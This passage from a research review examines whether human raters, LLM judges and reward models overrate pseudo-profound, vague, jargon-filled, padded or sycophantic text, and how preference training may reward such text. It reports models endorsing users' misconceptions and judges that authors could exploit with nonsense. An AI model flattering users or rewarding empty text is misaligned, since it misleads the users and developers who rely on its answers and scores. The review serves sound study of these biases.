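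Several experiments support part of this account. *Who said it?* (2020) presented random sentences and meaningful quotations on their own, inside a short story, or under the name of a famous author. It reports that a context such as an author's name made the random sentences seem more profound but had no consistent effect on the meaningful quotations.

Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?*, compared admired speakers, such as the Dalai Lama, with less admired ones, such as Kim Kardashian, in two experiments with 571 people. Participants searched harder for meaning in pseudo-profound statements when the speaker was admired, but not in mundane or motivational statements. Participants also found statements from admired speakers more profound and liked them better.

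The largest experiment measured credibility rather than profundity. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each person read one statement from a supposed scientist, pictured with a chalkboard, and one from a supposed spiritual guru, pictured with stars. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on average, a standardised effect of 0.41. The scientist's average rating was higher in every country, although the gap was smaller among more religious people. In *The effect of source credibility on the evaluation of statements*, van der Miesen, van der Lande and colleagues (2022) found a difference in the same direction for spoken statements about the cosmos.

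Hoogeveen and colleagues named a source in every condition, so we can't tell from their result whether the scientist raised the ratings or the guru lowered them. Their participants may not have been very gullible. The median rating was the midpoint of the scale, which many people may have used to mean that they couldn't tell. The effect is about as large as one would expect for ordinary messages. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that puts the effect of a credible source on people's attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42, although the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

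Other researchers have not found what Sperber's account predicts. *Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source we trust?* (Brogden, 2020), an undergraduate thesis that Pennycook supervised, found that naming the source had no direct effect on profundity ratings. *Persuasion and Pragmatics* (Martin, Summerville and Wickline, 2017) tested the guru effect itself in two experiments. A more credible source improved people's attitudes to messages they had no strong feelings about, but the difficulty of the text had no significant effect. Martin and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Sperber's model.

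There is therefore fairly good evidence that people think better of nonsense when it is attributed to a respected name, but mixed evidence that the name has a larger effect when the text is obscure. For chatbots, the name matters more in ordinary use than in preference training. Raters comparing two anonymous answers have no reason to trust one source over the other, whereas a user who already believes a chatbot is brilliant may assume that a puzzling sentence makes sense.

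### Do technical detail and obscure words help?

A text's contents can also make it seem authoritative. Suppose a chatbot explains that people sleep badly before exams "because the brain's sleep circuits are less effective at producing sleep". This mentions the brain but explains nothing, because it only repeats that people sleep badly. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience made claims seem better to readers, and one in which a nonsense equation did the same. These effects appeared only among people with little training in neuroscience or mathematics, so developers who want raters to recognize technical padding have some reason to use specialists. Replications suggest that a picture of a brain may not be enough to make a claim seem better.

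Profound-sounding words can also make images seem more profound. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, asked 818 people across four studies to rate abstract images. Computer-generated images seemed more profound with a random title such as *The Deaf Echo* than with no title. Mundane titles such as *Canvas 8* did not have this effect, so simply having a title was not enough. An empty closing line might similarly improve readers' impression of a whole chatbot answer, though the rest of an answer, unlike an abstract image, makes claims that readers can judge.

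However, readers can also prefer plain writing to difficult writing. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes an "easiness effect" in which non-experts, in several studies, found easily understood texts more credible than harder ones and felt more confident judging the claims without an expert. Pennycook and colleagues' participants likewise preferred plain quotations to buzzwords.

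These findings are compatible if a sentence can be easy to read and still hard to restate. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" has four words, and most adults know all of them. "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence" is easier still. Readers may finish such a sentence without the effort that would warn them they haven't understood it. The experiments above did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, telling chatbots to write simply would remove jargon but leave many empty sentences in place.

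Asking readers to explain things may work better. *The psychology of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2024), an overview of eight follow-up studies, describes one in which people became less receptive to pseudo-profound statements after thinking about how things work or about the reasons behind statements. Writing out a restatement takes similar effort, so it may make raters stricter too. Another of the studies found that people overestimate their own ability to tell meaningful statements from meaningless ones and underestimate other people's. A company that wants raters who can spot empty answers should therefore test them on examples rather than rely on their own assessments of their ability.

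## Can language models tell empty sentences from meaningful ones?

A company that doubts its human raters can replace them with an LLM judge, but this helps against empty language only if the judge overrates such language less than they do. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* by giving GPT-4 and five other models the sentences and five-point scale that Pennycook and colleagues had given to people. All six models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the experiment, and some of its problems recur in their work.

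The researchers used three sets of thirty pseudo-profound sentences. The first came from the second study in Pennycook and colleagues' 2015 paper. The researchers generated the second set by the same method, and made the third by swapping words between the original sentences while keeping the grammar. For comparison, they added ten mundane statements and ten motivational quotations, also from the 2015 paper. The new sets were a sensible precaution because the original sentences had been on the web for years, alongside a paper that calls them bullshit, so a model could have learned that label without being able to judge the sentences. Ratings didn't differ between the three sets, which suggests that memory had little effect on the results.

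Each model rated the sentences under ten prompts. One prompt repeated the instructions that the human participants had read, two added examples, and seven asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran every experiment 20 times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

GPT-4 gave the pseudo-profound sentences an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. The paper presents 3.70 as a result for the models in general, but the figure appears to be GPT-4's alone, because the main text reports statistics only for that model. Like people, GPT-4 rated the mundane statements lowest, the pseudo-profound ones higher and the motivational ones highest.

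### Did people see through the sentences?

Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat 3, the middle of the scale, as the line between profound and not profound. By that standard, people detected the empty sentences and GPT-4 didn't.

The wording of the scale doesn't support this, because even a 2 means "somewhat profound". The human average of 2.56 is about halfway between that and "fairly profound", so people didn't reject the statements on average either. GPT-4's average was about one step higher, between fairly and definitely profound. A model that answered 2 to every statement, including the one about newborn babies, would pass the midpoint test without distinguishing between any of them.

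A further, small problem is that the original thirty sentences seem to include the ten real tweets by Deepak Chopra from the same study, since twenty random sentences averaging 2.46 and ten tweets averaging 2.77 have a combined average of 2.56. If so, Chopra wrote a third of the supposedly meaningless sentences and may have meant something by them.

### Generosity and discrimination

The previous section distinguished raters like Ana, who score everything highly, from raters like Chloe, who can tell quotations from random sentences. The same distinction separates the six models that Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested.

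| Model | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher for all three kinds of statement, by similar amounts |
| Llama-2 13B, with and without RLHF | Higher, especially for pseudo-profound sentences |
| Flan-T5 XL and Vicuna 13B | Higher for pseudo-profound sentences only |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | Lower, even for motivational quotations |

Flan-T5 XL and Vicuna had the clearest trouble telling empty sentences from quotations. They rated the empty sentences higher than people did but rated the quotations about the same, so the gap between the two shrank. GPT-4 rated everything higher, so its gap stayed about as wide as the human one. With only ten mundane statements and ten quotations, though, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

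The harm done by a judge that rates everything too high depends on its task. If it compares two answers, adding a point to both doesn't change the result. If it scores answers one at a time and a rubric gives credit for insight from 3 upwards, a random sentence rated 3.70 gets credit and one rated 2.56 doesn't. A developer can correct for ratings that are all one point too high by raising the threshold, but changing the threshold can't fix a judge's inability to tell empty sentences from meaningful ones.

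The models' ratings also followed people's ratings of individual sentences to some extent. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this relationship strong, but in their regression, which accounted for the kind of statement, the prompt and the randomness setting, a sentence that a model rated one point higher had a human rating only 0.15 points higher on average. Model ratings therefore can't simply replace human ratings sentence by sentence.

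### Examples helped GPT-4, but reasoning had no room to

One prompt showed the model one example before asking for a rating, and another showed three. With these prompts, GPT-4's ratings of pseudo-profound sentences fell until they no longer differed significantly from people's, while its ratings of mundane statements and quotations stayed about the same. This is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-4 could tell the sentences apart, because a model that had only become stricter would have rated the quotations lower too. The examples had less effect on the other models, which still didn't reject the empty sentences.

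The examples may have led GPT-4 to check whether a sentence had a meaning, or they may only have taught it to give low ratings to strings of cosmic buzzwords. Someone could test this with empty sentences in a different style, such as management jargon. If the examples lowered ratings only for sentences that resembled them, GPT-4 had learned to recognise a style.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues were surprised that the seven prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference to the ratings. But they had each model reply with a single token, which they read as the rating. Step-by-step reasoning works by having a model write intermediate text that its later tokens can draw on, and a one-token reply has no intermediate text. The result therefore shows very little about the effect of reasoning, and it leaves open whether a model would become stricter if it first had to restate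 the sentence in plain words.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues compared Llama-2 with and without RLHF, a form of preference training, and the version with RLHF rated every statement higher. They describe this only as a hint about the effect of RLHF. The comparison covers a single pair of models, which probably differ in more than RLHF because developers usually carry out instruction fine-tuning first. If the version without RLHF was a base model, its ratings may not reflect much judgment. Rating everything higher also doesn't mean that a model has become worse at telling statements apart. Liang and colleagues later measured what models write, rather than how they rate statements, and report that RLHF increased all four kinds of bullshit in their taxonomy.

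### Does a model hold information that its ratings don't show?

A model might internally represent the difference between empty and meaningful sentences and still rate them inaccurately. In a 2026 student research report, *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, Thomas looked for such a representation in Llama-3 8B, a small base model from Meta.

A language model converts each token in a sentence into a long list of numbers, which it uses to predict the next token. Thomas averaged the lists from the model's last layer to get one list of 4,096 numbers for each sentence, called an embedding. Sentences that the model processes in similar ways have similar embeddings.

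Thomas collected 200 profound, 200 pseudo-profound and 200 mundane sentences. The profound ones were quotations from writers such as Sophocles, Tolstoy and Toni Morrison, taken from a quotations website. A program made the pseudo-profound ones, such as "You are constantly transcending into understanding", by filling 130 sentence templates with terms like "infinity" and "quantum field". Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the mundane ones, such as "Markers dry out when caps aren't replaced".

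A simple classifier then sorted the sentences using only their embeddings. It was right 98.33% of the time, and the only errors Thomas reports were two misclassified quotations. Thomas tested it on sentences it hadn't trained on, so the accuracy doesn't come from memorizing labels. That would otherwise be a concern, because a classifier can fit any labels it trains on when each embedding has more numbers than there are sentences.

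It is unclear what the classifier detected. All the pseudo-profound sentences came from one set of templates, so it could have recognized them by their repeated patterns. The quotations share a literary style, as Thomas acknowledges, and many are famous enough that they were probably in Llama-3's training data. A classifier could therefore succeed by separating often-repeated sentences from new ones.

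The quotations also used much more common words than the template sentences, although Thomas matched the two groups closely on concreteness (averages of 2.47 and 2.41 on a five-point scale). Word frequency averaged 5.95 for the quotations and 5.26 for the template sentences on a scale where each point means a tenfold difference, so the typical word in a quotation was about five times as common. If both groups follow a bell curve with the spread that Thomas reports, a rule that used only word frequency would sort them correctly about 80% of the time.

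The labels are based on where a sentence came from, which is not quite the same as whether it makes a claim. "Our inner self reveals itself as the doorway to compassion" is labeled pseudo-profound because the program produced it. But a reader might well restate it as "looking inward can make you kinder", and if other readers agreed, the sentence would make a claim under the working definition.

Thomas also compressed the embeddings into three dimensions, preserving the distances between sentences as far as possible. In this map, the mundane sentences were mostly separate, while the quotations and the template sentences partly overlapped. The map's main axis correlated with concreteness (0.66) but not with word frequency. Thomas concludes that the model represents features that go with profundity, such as abstractness, but not profundity as a distinct dimension.

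This conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the map shows. The main axis shows what varies most in the chosen sentences, and a third of them were about things like potted plants and sourdough. Concreteness would probably dominate any such collection. Empty and meaningful abstract sentences could still differ along some smaller direction, and finding it would require abstract sentences of both kinds in the same style.

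For the chat version of Llama-3, Thomas instead had the model rate the similarity of every pair of 180 statements from 0 to 100, in both orders. The map built from these ratings had more overlap between the categories, and Thomas suggests that training on human feedback may blur the difference between profound and pseudo-profound sentences.

That is possible, but the two maps don't measure the same thing. One comes from numbers inside the base model and the other from the chat model's answers to a question, so the difference in method could account for all of the extra overlap. The question was also about similarity in general. A quotation about the soul and an empty sentence about the soul share a subject and vocabulary, so a rater who could easily tell which was empty might still give the pair a high score. Extracting embeddings from both versions of the model would be a fairer comparison.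 Thomas proposes another improvement, asking the chat model about profundity directly.

### High marks for literary nonsense

More recent models have also given high ratings to nonsense, at least when asked to judge literary quality. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes how Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with a very plain text that opens "The man walked down the street. It was raining". He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as body parts, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

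The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models consistently rated such nonsense above simpler text, even with their reasoning features switched on. Reasoning before answering, which the models in the 2023 experiment had no room to do, evidently isn't enough to make a model rate nonsense lower when the prompt asks about style.

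AFP gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and Heilig's research had not been peer-reviewed. Unlike the tests above, this one measures literary quality, and a text can score high on that without making a claim. A person who admires experimental poetry might also give the nonsense a high score. The plain version is dull, so a model could rate the nonsense above it and still rate good prose above both.

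Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate the argument. Their evaluations changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. This result is harder to excuse as a matter of taste, because nonsense gives an argument no further support and so shouldn't improve its evaluation. The effect went in both directions, so it isn't a simple preference for grand language. Still, developers can't assume that a judge will ignore empty padding around a real argument.

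Heilig also noticed that GPT had started to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment" after he published a similar study in August 2025. He thinks this suggests that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases, or discussions of them, may instead have entered the training data. Either way, a model can learn to recognise published examples of nonsense without getting better at noticing new ones, so such tests need fresh sentences each time.

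Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, told AFP that this is a way in which an AI "can have its rational judgment short circuited", but he wasn't sure humans are so different. Pennycook and colleagues' results partly support him, since most of their participants found at least some depth in random sentences. Shevlin was more worried about processes in which people rarely check what the AI does, such as academic journals using language models to review submissions, where an author could deliberately exploit such a weakness.

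Heilig has also suggested that the cause is OpenAI's training, which he thinks optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. This is a conjecture, because his tests show that GPT models rate such text highly but don't show which judgments OpenAI used in training. He reports that the effect persisted across several versions of the models. This would be expected if each version learned from the previous one's ratings, but it could also happen because every version learned from much the same text, including plenty of admired writing that is dense and obscure.

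### Fancy words or elaborate sentences?

If these models give high scores because of grand vocabulary, replacing it with ordinary words should lower the scores. To test this, Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, rewrote famous passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell by hand in several ways. In one version, "124 was spiteful", from the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, became "124 was mean". Other versions flattened the rhythm, removed the imagery, made the voice generic or broke up the sentences. A final version combined all these changes.

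DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored every version out of 10 in five runs. QwQ, a reasoning model from another developer, scored each version once. The table shows the average drop in score, in points, after each change.

| What the rewriting weakened | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
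| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

For both models, simplifying the vocabulary caused the smallest drop, and changing the sentence structure or voice caused much larger ones. The QwQ figures are rough, since weakening everything caused a smaller drop than weakening the voice alone.

The deductions also varied widely around the averages, depending on the author. DeepSeek R1 took 5.7 points off Woolf for losing her voice but only 0.4 off Orwell for losing his. The models may have overlooked plainer vocabulary in some famous passages because they recognised them. In a related test with 30 texts, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work in its reasoning for six of them, including the passages from *Beloved* and *Mrs Dalloway*. Recognition can't explain everything, though, because the scores still fell sharply when Moëll weakened all the features together.

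DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often described precise vocabulary and word choice as strengths of the texts it rated highly, but simplifying the words hardly changed its scores. Because a judge's explanation of its scores may be wrong, developers should test what affects the scores by changing the text and rescoring it.

Heilig raised scores by adding unusual words, while Moëll barely lowered them by removing such words. The results may differ because Heilig changed more than the vocabulary. His plain text consists of three short, flat sentences and closely resembles Moëll's most heavily weakened version of *Beloved*: "The house was bad. It had bad feelings. The women knew." DeepSeek R1 gave such versions between 2 and 5 points. If GPT models score choppy prose as low, Heilig's plain text started with a low score, and almost any elaboration, sensible or not, could have raised it.

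Every version of every passage in Moëll's experiment made sense, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat nonsense. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean", for example, makes the wording plainer but keeps nearly the same meaning. To test whether a judge responds to meaning, someone would have to keep the elaborate sentence structure and substitute words that don't fit together. If a judge gave "124 was spiteful" and "124 was logarithmic" the same score, it would be responding almost entirely to the form of the prose.

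### Nonsense in the question

All of these experiments test how a model rates a text, but chatbot users rarely ask for ratings. They are more likely to put the nonsense in a question, such as "How do I bring my sleep into line with my quantum rhythm?" A model that gives the phrase "quantum rhythm" a low rating might still answer with five confident tips for adjusting it. A model that does well on a rating test therefore won't necessarily challenge a meaningless question.

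A test for this has to include sensible questions with unfamiliar words, such as "Can an adenosine antagonist shift my circadian phase?", because otherwise a chatbot that objected to every technical term would get a perfect score. The test also has to accept more than one good reply. If a user asks how to restore their "quantum rhythm", the chatbot could say that the term has no established meaning and ask what the user meant. It could also guess that the user means the body clock, say so, and recommend getting up at the same time every day. It fails if it explains what a quantum rhythm is and how to restore it, because that answer is either empty or made up.

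## Do human raters and reward models prefer empty answers?

A model that rates random sentences as profound might still choose the more useful of two answers. Preference training depends on such choices, so the hypothesis needs evidence from paired comparisons. The main experiment is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, in which Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people, reward models and LLM judges pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The five features were vagueness, needless length, jargon, sycophancy and list-like structure. Vagueness is the closest to emptiness as defined above, but none of the five is the same thing.

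### Making two answers that differ in one way

Existing vague answers may also be shorter or have more spelling mistakes than specific ones, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of vagueness. A language model can rewrite a specific answer as a vague one, but it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *RATE* by rewriting the answer twice.

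One example is a film review full of typos that begins with the word "It". A reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference. Someone who compared only the first two scores would have wrongly attributed the two-point rise to removing the opening vowel.

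Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method. GPT-4o answered a question, made its answer vaguer, and then made the vague version specific again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, because both rewrites contained GPT-4o's incidental changes.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right result on average under two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and those changes must affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. The typo example meets the first assumption because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions.

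### Questions, raters and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues made answer pairs for 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they took 78 questions that people wrote about research on how computers process language, and generated 22 more. They reasoned that scientific questions need detailed answers, so preferring vague ones would be a clear flaw.

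Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They could declare a tie and had to give a written reason for their choice. Paid online participants judged four of the features. The vagueness pairs required expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those.

The researchers then tested four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, Skywork. They also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as LLM judges. These judges are now more than a year old, and the researchers prompted them to give a verdict before justifying it.

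### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it prefers the other version. Let hᵢ record the human majority's choice in the same way. With N pairs,

model skew = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

human skew = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

miscalibration = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m_N − h_N|) / N

Suppose a model prefers the vague answer in eight of ten pairs, and people prefer it in three of those eight and in neither of the other two. The model's skew is 0.8 and the human skew is 0.3. Their preferences differ on five pairs, so miscalibration is 0.5.

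Equal skews don't guarantee agreement. If the model had chosen the vague answer in three of ten pairs and people had chosen it in three different ones, both skews would be 0.3 but miscalibration would be 0.6. A model should therefore match people's skew and have low miscalibration. A skew of 0.5 isn't necessarily ideal, because people may have good reasons to like or dislike the feature.

### What people and reward models chose

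The table gives averages for the four reward models.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | About 41% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 13% |

On vagueness and jargon, the reward models predicted the human majority's choice no better than a coin toss, which would produce a miscalibration of about 50% whatever people preferred.

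Reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favour jargon overall, but they chose it much more often than people did. In the vagueness and length comparisons, they chose the version people considered worse more than half the time. They chose the vaguer answer in 61% of about 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of nearly ten points, so their preference for vague answers may be slight.

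LLM judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. Their skew towards sycophantic answers was about 75–85%, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the human majorities are unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement as a weighted score, which implies that all three raters agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs the paper counted, but on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time. Miscalibration on length and sycophancy may therefore partly reflect noise in the human votes, which no model could predict.

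The vagueness votes were more consistent, but they came from three researchers who knew what the experiment was about and could probably recognise the vague versions. Ordinary users might have been more forgiving, particularly on a subject they didn't know.

The vagueness pairs may also break one of the assumptions behind double rewriting. GPT-4o had to make an answer vague by mentioning many aspects of the subject without explaining them, then make it specific again by explaining the most relevant aspect in depth at roughly the same length. A broad survey is more likely to turn into a list than a detailed explanation is. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", and the specific answer is ordinary prose. The reward models' strong preference for structure could therefore account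 for some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

That printed example answers the question "How has clarification question generation been studied in the NLP community?" Most human raters preferred the detailed answer, though someone new to the field might reasonably want a broad survey. The vague answer is poor but not completely empty, because it tells the reader that researchers use both automated and human evaluation.

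### Could a slight tilt in the training data explain the difference?

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time.

A small preference like this can produce a large skew. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Suppose a reward model learned exactly that gap and nothing else about jargon. Given two answers that differed only in jargon, it would always score the one with jargon 0.18 higher. Skew measures only how often the answer with jargon scores higher, not by how much, so the model's skew would be 100% even though it had matched the raters' mild preference perfectly.

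The actual reward models had a skew of 47.5% on jargon, so they hadn't learned such a simple rule. Their choices were closer to the training data than to the choices of people in the experiment, who chose jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, which raters have reason to reward. Rewriting adds the jargon without the expertise, but a reward model that has learned to associate the two may score the answer as if it had both.

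This explanation fits vagueness less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues report biases towards structure and jargon in the training data, but report none towards vagueness. They suggest that raters penalise vague statements too little because such statements are hard to disprove, but this hasn't been tested.

They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences in the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people tended slightly to reject these features while the reward model tended to choose them. This is good evidence that the two differed on these pairs, but it doesn't show that the preference data used to train the reward model caused the difference. Developers build reward models from language models already trained on much of the web, and the preference could have come from that earlier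 training. Bharadwaj and colleagues later reduced the skew by training on pairs in which the vague answer is marked as worse. This shows that preference data can change the reward model's preference, but doesn't establish where the preference came from.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a more general analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that if the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' choices exactly, a faulty type of answer gets a higher average score when its average log-odds of winning are positive. (The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning.) They study answers that agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics would apply to vague answers too.

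Vague answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they have a 55% chance of winning in nine out of ten matchups and a 10% chance in the tenth. They win 50.5% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.20 in each of the nine matchups and −2.20 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.04, and the reward model scores vague answers slightly lower. Raters who slightly favor vague answers in most matchups could therefore still train a reward model to penalize vagueness, provided they sometimes reject it decisively.

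Reward models often fail to penalize answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question containing such a belief, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Researchers studied raters' preference for agreement before they studied vagueness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 record how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's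 beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Another experiment used 266 popular misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a preference for answers with reasons, since the bare correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, although it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

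More recent work finds that the preference for agreeable answers depends on the raters and the task. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often raters chose the more agreeable of two answers with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right. However, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which may make them more likely to choose answers that take their side.

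### Do raters reward length?

Length bias has been studied for even longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews this research and credits *A Long Way to Go* (2023) with finding that longer answers were over-represented among chosen answers in preference datasets. A reward model could learn from this that length is a sign of quality. It often is, because a longer answer may contain more information.

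Later results are mixed:

- Human-chosen answers are only slightly longer on average in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses.
- In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose the longest of five answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts. Random choice would have picked it 20% of the time.
- An older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics questions, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them.
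- Among medical answers, winners were systematically longer without being safer, according to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026).

LLM judges also differ in how they rate padded answers. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) had judges compare answers with expanded versions that were no better than the originals. Three judges favoured the expanded versions, while Claude slightly disfavoured them. All of these judges usually identified a complete answer as better than a truncated one, so even the three that favoured padding were responding to content as well.

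When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models with their double-rewriting method, they found a much smaller effect of length than they got by simply comparing long and short answers. They conclude that the length bias reported in some earlier studies may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

People's apparent preference for length may have a similar explanation. They choose longer answers somewhat more often in ordinary data, but in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment they chose the artificially lengthened version only 33.7% of the time. Raters seem to like length when it adds information and dislike it otherwise. They also prefer the shorter answer in some real comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much formatting.

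### Why did readers enjoy the kitschier stories?

We can hope that careful raters would resist all these faults even when a reward model rewards them, but there is less reason for that hope with fiction. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models produce kitsch, meaning work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. The paper uses three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka, which are that kitsch relies on stock emotions, presents its subject in a familiar and instantly recognisable way, and adds little to what people already associate with that subject.

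The researchers chose ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a fiction competition. GPT-4o summarised each story's premise in fewer than 20 words and then wrote a new story from the summary alone. Both stories in one pair are about a drunken parent's guilt. In GPT-4o's version, a father clutches a dead child's stuffed lion, and the story ends with the thought that "maybe, just maybe" he could honour her memory by changing.

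In a pilot study, readers split almost evenly over which stories were kitschier, largely because they meant different things by the word. In the main study, 101 readers therefore chose a definition of kitsch before comparing the stories, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Readers | Judgments that GPT-4o's story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to stock emotions | 35 | 85.1% |
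| Is instantly easy to understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Is bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Suits a niche or ironic taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The first two definitions match Kulka's criteria, and readers who chose them usually found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. Almost half of the readers chose another definition, and they more often found the human stories kitschier.

Readers preferred GPT-4o's story in 67% of comparisons, and the results were similar whichever definition of kitsch they had chosen. Klinge and colleagues suggest that readers liked the stories because they were kitschy, since people tend to enjoy things that are easy to take in. As evidence, they note that readers who defined kitsch as easy to understand enjoyed GPT-4o's story 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier one, and 52% of the time when they thought the human one was. But this definition also describes a kitschy story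 as "skillfully written and pleasant to read". Someone who applied it carefully would be likely to enjoy the kitschier story, so the result partly follows from the definition.

The overall preference doesn't depend on that definition, but the evidence for it comes from ten pairs and one model. Klinge and colleagues attribute the preference to RLHF, which rewards whatever people like. They didn't test a version of the model from before RLHF, so their experiment can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of learning to imitate popular fiction.

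Kitsch isn't the same as emptiness. The story about the father is clear and easy to retell, and stories, like poems, don't have to make a claim. Kitsch comes closest to emptiness when it presents a commonplace as a discovery. If the father had asked a chatbot how to stop drinking, "maybe you can honour her memory by changing" would be a trivial answer with a strong emotional effect.

Even so, the experiment shows a problem for preference data. Many readers could tell that a story relied on stock emotions and still enjoyed it more. An ordinary comparison would record only which story they preferred, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would score that story higher. Developers would have to ask readers separately whether a story relied on stock emotions.

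### Where people and their models differ

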